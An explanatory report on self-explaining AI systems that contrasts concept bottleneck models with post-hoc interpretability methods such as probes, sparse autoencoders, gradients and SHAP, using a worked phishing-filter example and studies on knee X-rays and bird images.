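# Self-explanation in AI systems: controllable concepts and traceable reasoning as design requirements

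## What does it mean for an AI system to explain itself?

A self-explaining AI system explains its outputs using the same concepts and relations it used to compute them. For example, a loan program might compare an applicant's income with a fixed minimum, refuse the loan because the income is too low, and print that comparison as the reason. By contrast, most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which compute an output through an enormous amount of arithmetic on numbers without names. To find out why a network produced a particular output, researchers usually have to investigate it after training.

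A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model, made afterwards by a method that played no part in the model's training or computation. In self-explanation, the system itself produces the account from the concepts and relations behind its output. This requires controllable concept formation, which means that people can set, inspect and change the concepts the system computes with. It also requires traceable reasoning, which means that people can follow the steps from those concepts to the conclusion. The pairing of these two requirements draws on several literatures, from symbolic logic to the engineering of language models, and has no founding text.

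### Why a network's numbers carry no labels

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. For example, a network might separate phishing emails (fraudulent messages that try to get passwords or money from the reader) from legitimate ones. A program first turns the email into a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer, called a neuron, multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The neurons in the next layer do the same with the outputs of the first, and so on, until the last layer gives a single number, the probability that the email is phishing.

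A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights. They start out random. The procedure runs the network on many emails that people have already labeled with the right answer, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A large language model has billions of weights, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares the process to growing a plant, in that developers set the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that results.

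Labels are missing because training measures only the error in the output. One neuron in the filter may come to respond to urgent language because that helps lower the error, but no file records that this is the "urgency" neuron, and a second training run from a different random start may produce no such neuron. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs, traces most of the trouble with explaining networks to the fact that developers train for prediction, which doesn't require parts that a person would recognise.

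For years, the common view was that individual neurons were hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the standard account, in which a single neuron may respond to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names, depending on context. The usual explanation is superposition. A network with more features than neurons can let the features overlap, and they seldom interfere with each other as long as most of them are rare.

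Several results from the autumn of 2026 challenge this view. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI put the interpretable share in an earlier model at about 1.7%, by its most generous measure. The new figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on how broadly one defines "one job". But the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a separate study, examines what each neuron adds to the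 output and finds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

So the numbers may be much more readable than people thought. They still have no labels, though, and the label a researcher chooses depends on how the researcher examines them. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B that pushes the output towards the word "John", both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when that neuron activates doesn't mention John at all. Reading the neurons also doesn't give the developer any control over which concepts the network forms.

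### What an explanation is for

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares the definitions in earlier work and defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of a thing, in a given context and with a given goal. The wording "contributes to" is deliberate, since explaining usually takes more than one exchange. The goal matters just as much, because the same sentence will rarely serve people with different goals. If the filter blocks an email, the employee who was expecting it wants to know whether it is safe to open, while the engineer who maintains the filter wants to know why it keeps blocking this supplier.

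*Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence* (Rörbeck, 2022), a Reykjavík University master's thesis, adds that a good explanation meets its goal and can be checked by experiment. If someone says a door failed to open because it was locked, we can unlock it and try again. Rörbeck also cites a finding from psychology that people mostly ask contrastive questions, "why A and not B?", which show the explainer what knowledge is missing. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) goes further and would judge research on explaining networks by whether it enables concrete decisions and interventions outside that research.

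None of this guarantees that the explanation is true. An employee might be convinced that the filter blocked an email because of an odd sender address, and never learn that the network had reacted to the layout of the signature. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. The engineer especially needs faithfulness, because a convincing but unfaithful explanation leads to repairs in the wrong place.

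### Interpretable, explainable and self-explaining systems

Authors use these three words loosely, often as synonyms. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) was an early attempt to bring order to the terms, and it distinguished four kinds of system. In an opaque system, the user sees only the inputs and outputs. In an interpretable system, the user can also study how the mathematics turns inputs into outputs, for example by comparing the weights in a regression model. A comprehensible system emits symbols, usually words, along with its output and leaves the user to connect them. For example, a program might classify a photograph as a factory and list the objects it detected, and the viewer would use their own knowledge of what factories contain to connect the objects to the label.

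Doran and colleagues use a doctor to illustrate the difference between comprehensible and interpretable systems. The doctor gives a patient a few high-level findings and a diagnosis, as a comprehensible system does. The doctor can also outline for a colleague the technical reasoning that leads from symptoms and test results to the diagnosis, and the colleague can check it, as an analyst checks an interpretable model.

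Doran and colleagues object to both because a human still has to do the explaining. Two analysts with different background knowledge can look at the same weights, or the same list of objects, and explain the system's decision differently. Doran and colleagues therefore propose a fourth category, "truly explainable" systems, in which automated reasoning produces the explanation. Their sketch adds a reasoning engine and a store of domain knowledge to a comprehensible system, and the engine deduces how the symbols the system outputs relate to its decision. A human no longer has to produce the explanation, but it may not be faithful, because nothing in the sketch forces the system to reach its decision in the way the engine deduces.

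Rörbeck instead calls AI interpretable if people can interpret it, generally with a lot of work after the fact, and explainable if it can itself give valid explanations. An auto-explainable system generates explanations on the fly, with no human help and no extra training. A self-explaining system goes further and generates valid explanations of its own beliefs and actions. For an explanation to be valid, the system must support it with arguments that refer to causal relations. Rörbeck derives four requirements for building such a system, the first of which is causal knowledge, and concludes that neural networks can be interpretable at best, because they learn which things go together and not which things cause which.

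That conclusion conflates the question of why phishing emails look the way they do with the question of why this filter blocked this email. A filter that has learned only correlations provides no answer to the first. But the filter's own computation is a causal process, whatever it has learned about the world, and an account of that process can be right or wrong. Self-explanation, as used here, concerns the second question.

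Researchers also disagree about the "self". Leue and colleagues distinguish the system that explains from the system being explained, and call a system self-explainable when the two are the same. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies and defined self-explainability more loosely, as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. In their view, disclosing internal processes makes a system interpretable, but to explain itself the system must actively produce an explanation for a particular audience. They accept an external component as the explainer because it then becomes part of a larger system. Even so, only 24 of the 105 studies qualified, and most of those were concepts or prototypes.

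An external explainer may be good enough for an autonomous ferry or a smart home, the kinds of machine Beyer and colleagues have in mind. But a general definition of self-explanation that allows one is too broad, because a separate program can watch a system from outside and generate a plausible account of its behaviour that has little to do with how the system works. In this report, a system is interpretable if a person can study how it gets from input to output, explainable if it supplies information that helps a person understand it, and self-explaining only if that information comes from the concepts and relations that produced the output.

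### Two requirements, and why one is not enough

Madsen and colleagues define a concept more exactly than everyday speech does, as a pair. The first part is something the model computes with, such as a number that helps produce the output and that a person can change. The second is a description of what that number stands for. Both parts are required, so a number with no description is not a concept, nor is a description that plays no part in the computation. The description, called the concept label, consists of a name and a short explanation, such as "time pressure: the message urges the reader to act at once".

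Concept formation is how a system gets its concepts. People may list the concepts beforehand, or the system may find them in data. Concept formation is controllable if people can set, inspect and change the resulting concepts. A reasoning trace is the record of the steps from the concepts to a conclusion.

A system can have good concepts but no usable trace. Doran and colleagues point out that a comprehensible system may be opaque internally. Suppose the phishing filter correctly prints "time pressure" and "attachment request" beside each blocked email, but a separate network that never receives either concept decides what to block. If an employee changes one of the concepts, the decision will stay the same.

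An explanation can accurately record what a program did and still be false, and this can be hard to notice. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that combines a neural network with an explicit rule to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The network has to detect both from the camera image, but in training it receives feedback only on whether stopping was right. Since the rule treats the two concepts alike, the network can set "red light" to true for pedestrians as well, and the car will still stop every time it should. When it stops for a pedestrian on a street with no red light, its explanation will be that there was a red light. Every step of the trace is logically correct, and the trace records exactly what the program did.

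The error becomes dangerous when the rules change. In the second half of the example, engineers add an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. In an emergency, the car then drives on even with a pedestrian in front of it, because it has registered the pedestrian as a red light. Marconato and colleagues call such an error a reasoning shortcut. Accuracy on the original task doesn't reveal it, so somebody has to inspect the concepts themselves and be able to correct them.

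### A phishing filter, step by step

An invented email filter shows what the two requirements achieve together. A neural network reads the email and gives each of three concepts a score between 0 and 1. A short formula then turns the scores into a verdict. Engineers call this design a concept bottleneck model. Such a model learns named concepts from examples that people labelled, predicts those concepts from the input, and then predicts the output from the concepts.

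For one email the scores are 0.9 for time pressure, 0.8 for attachment request and 0.1 for known sender. The formula multiplies each score by a weight and adds a constant of −1. The weight on known sender is negative, because mail from a known sender is less likely to be phishing.

| | Score | Weight | Contribution | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
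| Attachment request | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Known sender | 0.1, corrected to 1 | −3 | −0.3 | −3.0 |
| Constant | | | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Sum | | | 1.7 | −1.0 |
| Probability of phishing | | | about 0.85 | about 0.27 |

The last row comes from the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), which turns any sum s into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and 1.7 gives about 0.85, so the filter blocks the email.

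The employee who was waiting for the email reads the contributions and sees the mistake. The sender is a supplier who has just moved to a new address. The employee sets "known sender" to 1, the sum falls to −1.0 and the probability to about 0.27, so the email goes through. Changing the value of a concept or an input to see how the output changes is called an intervention. Here it both corrects the decision and tests the explanation, as unlocking the door did in Rörbeck's example.

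Readers can also use the table to answer contrastive questions. Without the attachment request, the sum would have been 0.5 and the probability about 0.62, so the filter would still have rated phishing more likely than not. Without the time pressure, the sum would have been −0.1, and the filter would have rated phishing slightly less likely than not. The contributions add up exactly in the sum but not in the probability, so the same shift of 2.7 would hardly change the probability for an email that started with a sum of 10.

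The table doesn't show how the scores were derived from the email. The 0.9 for time pressure may reflect the phrase "within the hour", a run of exclamation marks, or a formatting feature that no person would call time pressure. A neural network produced that score, and its internal values are as unlabelled as any other network's. The filter explains how the concept scores lead to its verdict, but a user has to trust that the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

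### Five conditions

The value of such an explanation therefore depends on properties that one would want to check. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that existing definitions of interpretability don't describe how to formally test or design for it. The Guide Labs paper offers a testable definition. Madsen and colleagues name five conditions for what they call inherent interpretability, and the later sections test each kind of system against them.

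The first is that the concepts take part in the computation (the paper calls this nativeness). The phishing filter passes because it can't produce a verdict without the three scores, but the filter that prints its concepts beside a separately computed verdict does not.

The explanation also has to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. Madsen and colleagues call this "agreement" and require the predicted and observed changes in the output to differ by no more than a set tolerance. They measure the output as the raw score before it is converted into a probability, which corresponds to the sum in the table. Raising "known sender" by 0.9 at a weight of −3 should lower the sum by 2.7, and it does, from 1.7 to −1.0. The difference between the predicted and observed changes is zero when contributions simply add up, as they do here.

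An intervention is valid only if it is of a kind the model was trained for. If the formula was trained on scores near 1, setting "known sender" to 1 is valid, but setting it to 40 is not. The same applies to inputs. An engineer might delete the sender line to see how much it mattered, but if the network has never processed an email without one, its response reflects how it handles an unfamiliar input rather than the role of the sender.

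A model can meet these three conditions and still mislead, because they concern only the numbers. The fourth condition, interpretation, is that the labels are accurate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labeled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The model's arithmetic is still correct, and so is any prediction of what happens if someone turns the variable down, but a person relying on the label doesn't know that they are also turning down information about gender. Information that a concept variable carries beyond what its label covers is called leakage.

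The fifth condition concerns coverage, the share of an output that the stated concepts account for. The residual is the part they leave unexplained. Madsen and colleagues write the output score as the sum of the concepts' contributions plus the residual. They require the concepts to account for at least a set fraction of the prediction and the developer to report the rest. In the phishing filter, the residual is zero. Suppose that three concepts miss too many attacks, and the engineers add a fourth, unnamed channel, which contributes 4 to the sum for this email. Accuracy may well improve, but the employee's correction now lowers the sum only from 5.7 to 3.0. The probability is still about 0.95, and the email remains blocked for a reason that no label describes. Madsen and colleagues warn that such a decomposition can be exact but nearly useless.

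The definition doesn't specify the tolerance or the required fraction. A developer can satisfy it by choosing very lenient values, so calling a model inherently interpretable means little until someone states both numbers. Madsen and colleagues also apply the claim to particular questions about a model's output, not to every neuron, so the phishing filter could meet all five conditions while the network that scores the emails stays opaque.

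## How does this differ from explaining a neural network after training?

Most neural networks have no layer of named concepts. Suppose a company buys a phishing filter that uses millions of unlabelled numbers to turn an email into a probability. Its engineers can't look up a "time pressure" score, because the filter doesn't have one. But they can run the filter as often as they like, record every number inside it and change any of them. Post-hoc methods use this access.

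Some of these methods look for concepts inside the network, and others measure which parts of the input mattered. Madsen and colleagues review both kinds and conclude that each can succeed on a particular model, but that none guarantees the five conditions, because nobody trained the network to meet them. Other groups have tested some of these methods independently, which helps because Madsen and colleagues work for a company that builds the alternative.

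### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that detects one concept from a network's internal numbers. To build one for time pressure, the engineers label a few thousand emails as urgent or not urgent. They run the emails through the filter and record the activations at one layer (the outputs of that layer's neurons) as a list h. Then they fit weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for the urgent emails and negative for the rest. The filter's own weights stay fixed. If the probe also classifies new emails correctly, that layer's activations contain enough information to tell urgent emails from others.

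The filter may not use that information. A network that processes a whole email encodes many facts about it, and a probe can pick up any of them. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes recovered information very accurately from randomised embeddings (an embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a word), and another in which probes found features the network ignored when doing its task. So an accurate probe doesn't guarantee nativeness or agreement, and it doesn't show how the verdict would change if the email were less urgent.

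The engineers can also erase the direction w from the activations. If the verdict changes, that is some evidence that the filter uses the concept, but it isn't conclusive. The same direction may carry other information, and the filter may never have processed activations like the edited ones during training. Probes also need a separate set of labels for each concept, so they find only concepts that someone thought to label.

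### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a list of concepts. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a small number of ingredients. Its encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Each feature j has a fixed direction dⱼ, and the decoder adds these up to get an approximation of the original:

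ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ while limiting how many features are active at once. The popular TopK design enforces this limit by keeping only the k largest values and setting the others to zero. After training, a researcher or a language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and labels it. Researchers have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for emotional states this way.

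But a feature can help rebuild the activations without being something the network computes with, so rebuilding them doesn't establish nativeness or agreement. The labels come afterwards and may be wrong. The rebuilt activations are also incomplete, so the features miss some of what the network computes.

If the features were the network's own units, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find them again. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this on three language models. When SAEs with about 131,000 features were trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across different starts. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to break up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

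In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features recur. Each SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They counted a feature as recurring if another SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7 (1 means that two directions coincide, 0 that they are at right angles). On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The two studies used different models and different numbers of features, so the gap between these results and the 30% has no single known cause.

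Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable features worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to make up for those being active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. With longer training, their share levelled off at about 8%.

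As a group, though, the unstable features of one SAE cover much the same region of the activation space as those of another, so they aren't pure noise. Similarly, two surveyors could each map the whole of the same field, one using axes that run north and east, the other using axes that run north-east and north-west. A person who labels an unstable feature may therefore be labelling the SAE's choice of axes.

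A good label doesn't rule this out either. When Gerasimov and colleagues fitted SAEs to an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, stable features largely disappeared, but automatically written labels could still score well.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on working language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. It compares ordinary SAEs with versions that had either their feature directions or their pattern of activity fixed at random values, or their directions kept close to a random start. These baselines did almost as well on the usual measures.

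| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of the baselines are only partly random. In the version that stayed close to its random start, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. It could still gain a component of up to 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to the original, which leaves a lot of room for learning. The table shows that good scores on these measures aren't enough to establish that trained features are meaningful, as Korznikov and colleagues conclude, but I don't think it proves that the features are meaningless.

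Another test used artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. TopK found 43% of the true features, while the other three found only 7–9%, almost all common ones. For a phishing filter, the rare features might be the ones that matter, such as signs of an unusual attack.

Researchers may be able to avoid SAEs altogether. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are interpretable as they are, researchers can study the neurons themselves, which are part of the network's computation by definition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 were interpretable, but Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture raise the share to 99–100% with the same model size and training data. Researchers would still need to check the labels on neurons, and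 a retrained network might have different neurons, but interpreting the model would not depend on a second network.

### Gradients and perturbations

Other methods measure which parts of the email mattered, without examining the network's internals. Gradient attribution computes the derivative ∂s/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output score s changes when the input number xᵢ changes very slightly. A single backward pass gives this rate for every input number, so the method needs little compute. For a photograph, the result is usually a heat map, and for an email it might be a highlighted phrase.

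People usually want to know what would happen if the phrase weren't there at all, but a gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose the filter measures time pressure as p, between 0 and 1, and adds 4 × min(p, 0.5) to its score. An email with p = 0.9 gets 2 points for time pressure. The derivative at 0.9 is zero, since slightly more or less pressure doesn't change the score, so the heat map would leave the urgent phrases blank even though removing them would lower the score by 2. A gradient is guaranteed to agree with the effect of the change a person has in mind only if the network behaves almost linearly over that whole change.

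Perturbation methods make the larger change directly. The simplest, occlusion, blanks out one part of the input and records how much the score moves. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the features of the email one at a time, notes how much each one changes the score, and averages over every possible order. If v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are present, feature i out of n receives

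φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features. With 20 features there are already more than a million sets to score, so in practice programs usually estimate the sum.

Suppose an email filter gives a score of 1 to an email with both a link and an urgent phrase, and 0 to any other. SHAP averages what each feature adds to the score over the possible orders of adding them. Whichever feature comes second adds the whole point, so each receives 0.5. An advantage of SHAP is that these values add up to the full score. But deleting the link lowers the score by 1, so an engineer who read 0.5 as the effect of deleting it would underestimate the effect by half, because SHAP divides credit fairly under its own rules rather than predicting the result of an intervention.

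Neither perturbation method guarantees validity, for the same reason as with the deleted sender line. To compute v(S), a program has to fill the gaps with blanks, zeros or random text, which the filter may never have processed in training. Madsen and colleagues solve this by hiding words during training, so the network learns to handle blanks. This requires control over the training, and the explanation is then no longer purely post-hoc.

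### Why equally accurate models can give different reasons

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model that happened to come out of training. Suppose nearly every phishing email in the training data comes from a new sender and contains urgent language. One training run produces a filter that relies mostly on the sender, and another run produces a filter that relies mostly on the language. Both block the same emails in testing. When an employee asks why the filter blocked an email, the faithful answer is "the sender" for the first filter and "the language" for the second.

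Madsen and colleagues cite work showing that models with indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory attributions for the same input. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It matters when someone acts on an explanation. For example, if a supplier rewrites its emails in a calmer tone because of a filter's explanation, they might be blocked again after the company retrains the filter.

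Madsen and colleagues want to limit the problem by fixing the concepts in advance, so that the explanations from every training run use the same vocabulary. This makes two filters much easier to compare, but they can still put different weights on "time pressure" and "known sender", so their explanations for blocking the same email may differ.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that if many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple enough to understand. In her view, developers should look for those before they deploy an opaque model and try to explain it.

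Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Florida, a list of three short rules about age, sex and the number of earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. Anyone can check a decision against those rules by hand. She argued that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features.

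She also argued that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be equal to it, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which ones. This is a strong objection to simple models that imitate an opaque one, but a weaker objection to answers to narrow questions. For example, "The filter would have let this email through from a known sender" can be exactly right without describing the rest of the filter.

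Her evidence is also hard to apply to language models. Three rules can replace a risk score computed from a table of criminal records, but nobody has a short list of rules for writing a program or translating a novel.

### What post-hoc methods can do that a designed model can't

Defenders of post-hoc methods can argue that these methods apply to models people already use. The strongest language models weren't built around named concepts, and a company that finds one misbehaving needs to know what went wrong with that model, which a more transparent replacement wouldn't show. An investigator may also not know which concepts to look for, so a method that doesn't need a list of them has an advantage. Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the network's internal activity and observing the result.

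Natural language autoencoders, a tool from Anthropic, illustrate all three points. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, writes a short text about an activation. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The two train together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. Anthropic counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, because nobody can directly check what an activation encodes.

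The tool helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The texts repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model switched language, which suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. Researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. Anyone listing concepts in advance would be very unlikely to include "secretly a Russian speaker".

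Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an intervention test on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Claude had already planned its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. Then they added the difference between the two to Claude's activation. With strong enough steering, the "rabbit" rhyme disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were garbled.

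The texts also contain a substantial number of false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. The trained tools capture about 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbalizer is itself a black box and could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

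Related tools make different compromises. *LatentQA* trains a decoder to answer open-ended questions about activations. This lets a researcher ask about a particular concern, but the question can prompt a plausible guess. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens as a preliminary result. It uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model is representing. It is much simpler than a second language model but doesn't produce a written explanation.

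These tools have changed what some researchers are aiming for. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. That has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

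### A guarantee or a growing body of evidence

Suppose the engineers find a direction in their purchased filter that seems to stand for "known sender". They predict that strengthening it will lower the phishing score by a certain amount, test this on 1,000 emails and find that it does so in 970. That is good evidence about emails like the ones they tested, but much weaker evidence about a new kind of attack. They will also have to repeat the work whenever the company retrains the filter.

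In the concept bottleneck filter, the formula fixes the effect of changing "known sender" for every email, including future ones, so the engineers don't need to test it. For this reason, *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) argues that developers should design concepts into language models, and that interpreting a model after training gives the weakest guarantee that the concepts found are really there.

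The guarantee doesn't extend to the labels. If an attacker tricks the network into scoring a stranger as a known sender, the sum still falls by exactly the amount the formula gives. Shani acknowledges that a model may not really represent a concept built into its architecture. Researchers have run tests such as retraining from a new random start mostly on post-hoc methods, and Shani wants them to test designed concepts the same way.

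## How can people decide in advance which concepts a system uses?

The most direct way is to list the concepts before training and force the system to base every prediction on them, as in the concept bottleneck model behind the phishing filter. Around 2009, researchers used the same idea to build systems that first recognised attributes of a face or an animal and then used those attributes to identify it. Networks that went straight from the image to the answer soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks, and most later work builds on that version.

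### Two parts and two losses

The encoder g takes an input x, such as an X-ray, and outputs k numbers, one for each concept. The predictor f takes only those k numbers and outputs the answer f(g(x)). Developers can build such a model by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to k neurons.

Each training example needs an input x, the correct concept values c and the correct answer y. The concept loss L_C measures how far each predicted concept is from its correct value, and the task loss L_Y does the same for the answer. Without the concept loss, the k neurons would have no assigned meanings, like the network's other neurons.

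Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts, and the predictor learns separately from the correct concept values. The two parts meet only when the model is in use, so the predictor then has to work with estimates that are less accurate than the values it trained on. In sequential training, the encoder learns first and the predictor learns from its estimates, which lets it compensate for concepts that the encoder often gets wrong. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising

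L_Y + λ × (sum of L_C over all concepts)

The number λ sets how much the concept loss counts in the total loss. Suppose a change to the weights would lower the task loss by 0.02 but raise the concept loss by 0.05. With λ = 1, the total rises by 0.03, so training avoids the change. With λ = 0.01, the total falls by 0.0195, so training makes the change, even though the concepts then match their labels less well. A low λ therefore favors task accuracy over preserving the concepts' meaning, which is one way leakage can arise. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used the same two datasets as Koh and colleagues, notes that its results depend heavily on λ.

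### Knee X-rays and birds

One of these datasets contains 36,369 knee X-rays from people at risk of osteoarthritis. The model had to use ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. Radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. The other dataset contains 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. For comparison, Koh and colleagues trained a standard model on the answers alone.

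| Model | Knee error (root mean square, in grades) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard model | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the standard one with about a quarter of the training data. On the bird task, the independent and sequential models made clearly more mistakes than the standard one. Joint training removed most of the extra mistakes, but with λ at only 0.01. Newer bottleneck models do better. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) lists one from 2026 that identifies about 87% of the birds, though it also uses a stronger image network.

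Training a model to predict the concepts also identified them more accurately than looking for them in a standard model afterwards. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with about 9% for linear probes on the standard model.

In another experiment, Koh and colleagues trained models on images that paired each bird species with its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard model misidentified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48–50%. A network can use the background as a shortcut to the species, but the background is a poor predictor of wing colour because many species have black wings. Koh and colleagues warn that this advantage depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes between training and test.

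### What happens when an expert corrects a concept

To simulate an expert, Koh and colleagues replaced some of the model's concept values with the correct ones from the dataset. In the knee task, correcting just two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Corrections also helped in the bird task, but it took several to make a large difference. Each bird correction set several related yes-or-no attributes at once, such as those describing wing colour.

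How much corrections helped depended on how the model was trained. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten knee concepts were corrected, because its predictor had trained on correct values, but it was slightly worse than the others without corrections. The sequential and joint bird models had trained on the encoder's raw scores, which have no fixed maximum, so it isn't obvious which score should stand for a definite yes. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for yes and the 5th for no, which satisfies the validity condition. When they trained a knee model with λ = 0.01, which let its concepts diverge from their labels, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly less accurate.

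The predictor in the main knee model is a small three-layer network, so its grade is harder to read than the phishing score, which is a simple sum of contributions. When Koh and colleagues used a linear formula instead, the model was about as accurate before correction, but corrections helped less, for reasons they couldn't explain.

Correcting a concept changes only the model's estimate of the knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might be a good sign of arthritis without causing it. Telling the model that the knee is swollen can make its arthritis grade more accurate, but that doesn't mean reducing the swelling would cure the arthritis.

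No radiologist took part in these tests, and the simulated expert had an unfair advantage with the birds. The original attribute labels were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. Correcting the attributes of a crow photograph therefore meant copying them from a general description of crows, which partly gave away the species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the bird results are optimistic.

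### Who labels the concepts, and what it costs

If experts labelled ten concepts in each of 36,369 X-rays, they would have to make more than 360,000 judgements. Some concepts cost less to label because they require less expertise. For a set of chest X-rays, *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) distinguishes concepts that a non-expert can easily recognise, such as a fracture, from those that need a nurse or physician, such as an enlarged heart, and those that need a radiologist. Developers can also save money by reusing existing work. The labels for those X-rays, for example, came from radiologists' reports.

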